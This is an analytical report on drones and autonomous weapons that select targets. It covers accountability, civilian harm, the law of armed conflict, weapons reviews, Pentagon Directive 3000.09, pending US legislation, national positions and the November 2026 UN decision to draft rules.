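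When a drone searches alone, people make no decisions after the mission order that investigators could examine. The Department of Defense requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to do so "with appropriate care", and with such a drone nearly all of that care has to go into testing and the mission order. Swarms are even harder to investigate. Wood and colleagues warn that a swarm's "reasoning" may be so alien to people that it complicates any review after a mission. Investigators would need the sensor data and the messages between the drones, as well as the software's explanation.

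Even when the records are complete, it may be that nobody is guilty of a crime. Criminal guilt usually requires intent or a serious disregard of risk, and each person involved may have made only a small, honest mistake. The state can still be responsible for what its armed forces do, and it can compensate the victims and change its rules.

### Human dignity

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would object to machines killing people even if the machines made fewer mistakes. They believe that only a person who understands what death means should decide to kill someone, and that software that attacks because a score has passed 0.8 lacks this understanding. They also want whoever decides to be able to show mercy, as a pilot might by turning away after seeing a frightened soldier.

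Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that people who kill in war seldom reflect on each life they take. Artillery crews kill people they never see, and a pilot may act out of hatred or habit. Ukrainian units earn points for killing Russian soldiers, which hardly encourages such reflection. A civilian might also reasonably prefer an accurate machine to a respectful human who makes more mistakes.

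The dignity argument is strongest against software that selects people and has little force against an interceptor that rams an unmanned drone. It also counts against some weapons that keep a person in the loop. Wood and colleagues warn that software which recommends targets can let people offload the decision about who lives or dies. An operator who approves a box on a screen in six seconds may barely think about the person inside it. Requiring human approval protects dignity only if the operator has the time and information to make a real decision.

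### Whether machines could reduce civilian deaths

Nobody has published the figures needed to show whether letting machines select targets would kill more or fewer civilians. Holbrook and colleagues write that AI recommendations may save lives where AI outperforms people, but may cause deaths where people trust the AI too much and would have done better without it.

People make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Stress doesn't impair software, and a drone can wait for a better view without risking a pilot's life.

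To avoid civilian deaths, an attacker must identify targets correctly and also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That judgment depends on information about the wider battle that a detector doesn't have. McAuliffe worries that the incentives to deploy more autonomous drones will displace human decisions about proportionate force and the safety of non-combatants.

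Civilian deaths depend on the number of attacks as well as their accuracy. If machine selection halved the civilian deaths per attack but led an army to launch three times as many attacks, the total would rise by half.

Armies could gain some of the benefit without letting machines select targets. A pilot could choose the target, and software could block the attack if it detected a bus or a red cross. The software's false alarms would then block some legitimate strikes instead of killing civilians. The main risks are that crews under fire would switch the software off, or would come to assume no civilians were present whenever it didn't block an attack.

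## Rules on letting machines select and attack

No treaty deals specifically with drones that select their own targets. The law of armed conflict applies to them as it does to any other weapon, and some armed forces have added rules of their own. In November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules, but they did not agree on whether those rules would be binding.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

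Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target proves to be civilian.

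A pilot applies these duties to one lorry on a screen, but someone who launches a drone to search on its own has to apply them to vehicles that nobody has seen yet. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, holds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that an attack by such a weapon begins when a person activates it, since no human can make a legal judgement after that. In the ICRC's view, the commander must therefore make sure beforehand that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active.

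Distinction is easiest to satisfy with objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Other objects are military objectives only because of their use, location or purpose, which can change quickly. A requisitioned civilian truck is a lawful target only while it serves the army. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to attack such trucks could easily hit similar ones carrying fleeing civilians. Propane tanks at a petrol station, the probable target of the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, are not military by nature, so a planner would need specific evidence that the army was using them.

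Proportionality is harder to judge in advance because the commander doesn't know where or when the drone will strike. A tank in a field and the same tank beside a school may require different decisions, but the recognition software gives both the same label. States also disagree about how much counts as one attack. Some weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole. If fifty drones make up one attack, a commander could weigh the total advantage against the total harm, and the totals might hide one very harmful strike. The ICRC treats each selection of a target as a separate attack.

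Without a data link, a commander has to take nearly all the precautions before launch. The duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon. If a fibre-optic drone could do the same job with less danger to civilians, the commander would need a good reason to send one that searches for targets on its own.

The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to send an autonomous weapon after troop carriers if its user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger a strike. The earlier example, in which the drone had an 18 percent chance of attacking one of ten civilian vehicles on a road, would very probably fail this test. No detector is free of errors, and the law doesn't set an acceptable error rate. Military lawyers often ask instead whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have ordered the attack. That test allows for honest mistakes, but it is unclear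 how far it excuses errors whose frequency the commander knew in advance.

Attacks on people are the hardest to reconcile with these duties. Soldiers have no agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. It adds that using large numbers of drones that can't recognise surrendering or wounded soldiers might amount to denying quarter, the crime of fighting so that nobody survives.

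### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine and Russia have ratified the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

Lawyers reviewing a drone that selects its own targets need to know how often it picks the wrong ones in the places where the army expects to use it. A weapon that its users can't direct at a specific military objective is unlawful however carefully they plan the attack. The ICRC puts weapons in this class if their users can't understand, predict or explain how the weapons will behave. It is especially suspicious of software that keeps learning during an attack and of complex swarms whose behaviour people can predict only as probabilities.

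The objection to swarms seems too broad, because testers can predict the behaviour of any detector only as probabilities, just as they can with where an artillery shell will land. It matters more whether the tests covered conditions like those of the attack. A detector that stays unchanged after training can at least pass or fail such tests, but one that learns in flight is no longer the software that the reviewers examined.

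Reviews also depend on states judging their own weapons honestly. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish the results, so outsiders rarely learn which uses the reviewers considered or what error rate they accepted.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the source of the American definitions, is Pentagon policy rather than law. It does not forbid autonomous weapons, even ones that select people. Its main safeguard is a review in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The officials include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other requirements, the weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator.

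Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need. The waiver is most likely to matter in wartime, when the pressure to field an unproven drone is greatest.

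The directive also bars a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft from choosing new targets when its communications fail. The Ukrainian X-Drone quadcopters that could reportedly find and attack targets after losing contact with their pilots would break this rule in American service, unless the Pentagon had reviewed them as autonomous weapons.

According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. No public report contradicts this, but the Pentagon hasn't confirmed it either. One project that could produce such a weapon is Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

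### The rewrite, the defence bill and the new command

In a memorandum on AI in national security signed on 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, by early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

Congress is writing its own rules into the defence bill for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) compares the versions that the two armed services committees approved in June. The Senate version would write the directive's review process into law, so a defence secretary could not abolish it with a new policy. It would also set criteria for testing, require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.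 The House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leave far more of the content to the department.

The Senate text requires that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. A strict reading would exclude any drone without a data link. A looser reading would accept a drone that normally has a link but keeps searching if jamming cuts it. Militaries mostly want machines to select targets in places where they expect to lose contact, so the choice between these readings would matter more than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the committee takes from the directive.

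The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also assigned the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt. The department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, and testing rules will have little effect if the office has too few people to apply them.

The bill's prospects were uncertain in June, according to Liang. Congress was still working on it in early December, and the provisions may have changed in the meantime.

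The same Senate draft called for a command for robotics and autonomous systems. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced one, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command begin operating by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new command of this type, but the memo's two signatories wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no legislation.

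The command's mission is described as building affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. This doesn't change the rules on selecting targets, but the Pentagon could have to apply them more often, since a command that buys many new drones and updates them frequently will produce more cases for the senior reviewers.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A supplier can set stricter limits than the law does. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI companies to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". This includes autonomous weapons, since US law doesn't ban them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

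Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be important for defence. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that no company should dictate its operational decisions. The two sides disagreed less about whether the military should use such weapons now than about who should have the power to prevent their use. The Pentagon then took measures against Anthropic that Liang calls coercive and unprecedented.

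The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces fight. But if the government's rules are vague or about to change, a contract may contain the only firm limit. Such a limit has little effect on cheap attack drones, because their small recognition models usually come from other developers. It matters more for software that plans missions and assigns drones to targets.

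### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine officially requires a person to verify the target, a rule that the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy wants relaxed. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has acknowledged tests of systems that select targets by themselves. These tests are compatible with the rule if it covers only regular use. In that case, the rule's strictness depends on how large a trial may become. Russia's test groups reportedly involve dozens of drones a day, so calling an operation a test does not necessarily keep it small.

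An exception limited to air defence would be easier to justify than a general one. It could cover unmanned targets in a defined area of airspace and still require human approval for attacks on the ground. Because some interceptors can also attack ground targets, the exception would have to depend on the mission rather than the model of drone.

Russia maintains that existing law governs autonomous weapons. In a 2024 paper that it cited again in November 2026, it argued that the UN talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Existing law does apply, as the ICRC agrees, and the ICRC derives many of its proposed limits from it. But Russia's position leaves each state to work out those limits for itself, and the strikes on petrol stations suggest how loosely a state may set them. Clearer rules would not have stopped a government willing to ignore them, but they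 would have made the violation easier to establish.

China has supported banning only a very narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the UN experts, it described unacceptable weapons by five features, including that nobody can stop them once they are active, that they kill indiscriminately, and that they can learn and expand their abilities on their own. If a weapon must have all five to fall under the ban, a developer can avoid it by adding an off switch or freezing the software before launch. Most versions of the area-search drone would then remain legal, so China's support for a ban is limited evidence that it is willing to restrict such drones.

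### The UN decision of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, states gave their expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is over, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

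| Position | Who holds it | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| A binding protocol | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push | Existing law was not written for automated targeting |
| Voluntary norms | United States | Talks should not start with treaty prohibitions |
| No need for new law | Russia | Existing law already covers the technology |

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Israel, the United States and Russia opposed a binding instrument, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. A diplomat from a country in favour of new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

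Switzerland, which presided over the conference, defended the result as a significant step forward, and the experts now have a mandate to produce a text. But Russia or the United States can still refuse to make that text binding in 2028, and by then software that developers can revise within weeks will have changed many times. Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that chose to join it.

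Supporters could also try to get around a veto on starting talks. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that a majority of the convention's members, at least 65, could call a negotiating conference open to all states. The largest arms producers could still reject the result, and a treaty without them would have little direct effect on the war in Ukraine. But it could influence what other countries buy and what their companies are willing to sell.

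The experts already have a draft to build on. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July version would prohibit using autonomous weapons if the user can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It would also require human judgement and control, and testing in realistic and varied surroundings. An earlier version limited the weapons to targets that are military by nature, but that limit was gone by July. The draft never included a ban on targeting people. The July version is close to a detailed restatement of existing law, which may be why so many states could accept it.

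### Modules approved apart and joined later

An army might approve a navigation module, a detector and a tracker separately, and a later update might let the detector trigger lock-on without the pilot. Each part would still do what the army approved it to do, but together they would select and attack targets.

| Rule | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | The pilot judges each target | The commander must judge all possible strikes before launch |
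| Weapons review | The review covers a piloted weapon | A new review seems necessary, but the state decides |
| Directive 3000.09 | No senior review | Senior review, unless an exemption or waiver applies |
| Senate committee's text | Existing policy becomes law | Review by law, with records of how the software selects |
| Draft UN text | Not an autonomous weapon | Tests must cover identification, selection and attack |

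The law of armed conflict leaves a smaller gap than the other rules because it governs the attack, regardless of the weapon's components. Its weakness is that, at the time of the attack, a commander may not know that an update has changed whether a person or the machine selects the target, particularly if the screen and controls look the same as before.

Weapons reviews have a larger gap, because a state could properly review or exempt every part of a drone and never examine the combination, unless someone has a duty to report that the parts now work together. A tracking module is arguably not a weapon. Under the ICRC's definition, neither navigation nor locking on to a target that a person has chosen makes a drone autonomous, and software that only advises people is also excluded.

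The American directive deals with this better than most rules. It requires retesting after a weapon's software changes, and a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or intended targets change substantially. Letting a detector trigger an attack ought to count as a substantial change. Loosening the rule a tracker uses to recognise its target again is harder to classify. In the convoy example, a looser rule could make the drone attack a lorry the pilot hadn't chosen, but a developer might describe the change as better tracking in shade.

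Ukraine registers modules separately, and one attack drone needed a second approval just because of a new thermal camera. A software change is harder to spot, so approval would have to apply to a specific software version, and units would need a way to check which version each drone carries.

Modules can also be joined across aircraft. One drone may find and choose a lorry, then send the lorry's position to a second drone that only flies to coordinates. The first drone carries no explosive, and the second looks like an ordinary guided weapon. Just Security warns that definitions centred on the individual weapon may not fit autonomy spread across a network of platforms. The remedy is to review the whole chain from search to strike, which is harder for an army that buys the two drones and the network through different offices.

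### Fresh reviews after updates

The most direct way to regulate software that keeps changing is to review each version that affects target selection. Developers object that this would be too slow. If they release an update every two weeks and a review takes three months, they will release about six more versions before reviewers approve the first. During those months the enemy may learn to defeat the approved version, and soldiers will be tempted to install a newer one without permission.

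Reviewers could save time by matching the depth of review to the type of software update. A change to the flight controls might need only repeat tests, while a new target type, a lower confidence threshold or any link between the detector and lock-on would need a full review. Drones could also be built to run only software that carries the approving authority's digital signature. This would prevent a unit's workshop from linking the detector to lock-on without approval, but also from fixing a software fault during a battle.

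Sorting changes into major and minor works only if developers report them honestly, and developers have a commercial reason to describe a major change as minor. Random checks on drones already in service would help catch misreported changes.

### Limits on area, time and type of target

The ICRC wants a treaty to limit how long autonomous weapons operate, how large an area they cover and what they may attack, and to keep them away from civilians. Such limits are easy to state in an order, and software can enforce them. However, they reduce risk less than they appear to on a map, because civilians can move into an area where the weapon is allowed to attack.

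In the earlier mission against armoured vehicles at a road junction 15 km away, the drone flies there in nine minutes at 100 km/h and then searches for 20, so it may strike up to 29 minutes after launch. A car doing 60 km/h covers 29 km in that time. Even if reconnaissance shows an empty junction at launch, the commander would have to know about cars as far as 29 km away to be certain that none would arrive. Cutting the search to two minutes reduces the distance to 11 km, 9 km of which is due to the flight out.

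Armies will object that if a drone can wait for its target, limiting it to short searches in empty areas wastes much of its value. Outsiders can't easily check these limits, since mission settings are secret and a navigation error can move the search area without anyone noticing.

Restricting targets to those that are military by nature would help more. It would have ruled out the petrol stations, and it fits past practice, since militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships. But an army would give up a lot, because many of the most useful targets behind the front are ordinary lorries and vans. The rule also doesn't protect an armoured ambulance whose red cross the camera can't detect, or a crew that is walking away from its abandoned tank but is still close to it.

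The ICRC also proposes requiring that a human supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it. This is the most protective of its proposed limits and the one militaries have most reason to resist, because supervision needs a data link. A treaty that required supervision in every attack would allow supervised interceptors but ban most of the ground-attack drones developers are now trying to build.

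### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. The ICRC's wording covers weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any weapon whose target profile represents a person. This ban would still allow an autonomous drone to attack a tank with a crew inside. In an August paper, the ICRC (2026) stresses that it wants to ban only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons.

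A ban on autonomous weapons that target people makes sense because a person's legal status can change in seconds, while a tank usually remains a lawful target. It would also make such weapons harder for police forces and criminals to obtain, a danger that the ICRC raises separately from their use in war. Opponents can answer that infantry are among the main targets in Ukraine, and that an army short of soldiers would be giving up a weapon its enemy may keep.

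A drone set to attack motorcycles, for example, would be hard to classify, because its target profile is a vehicle but in practice it targets the rider. The ICRC's phrase about profiles that otherwise represent a person could cover this drone, though a manufacturer would surely dispute that.

Verification is even harder, because a drone that is supposed to avoid people needs software that recognises them, and an update could make the drone attack them instead.

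The ICRC points to the bans on anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers as precedents. The 1997 mine ban greatly reduced the use of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, and five other neighbours of Russia moved to leave. All three powers did accept the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which came before any army depended on them. Armies probably still depend less on drones that select people as targets than they did on mines in 1997, though X-Drone's quadcopters suggest that this may change.
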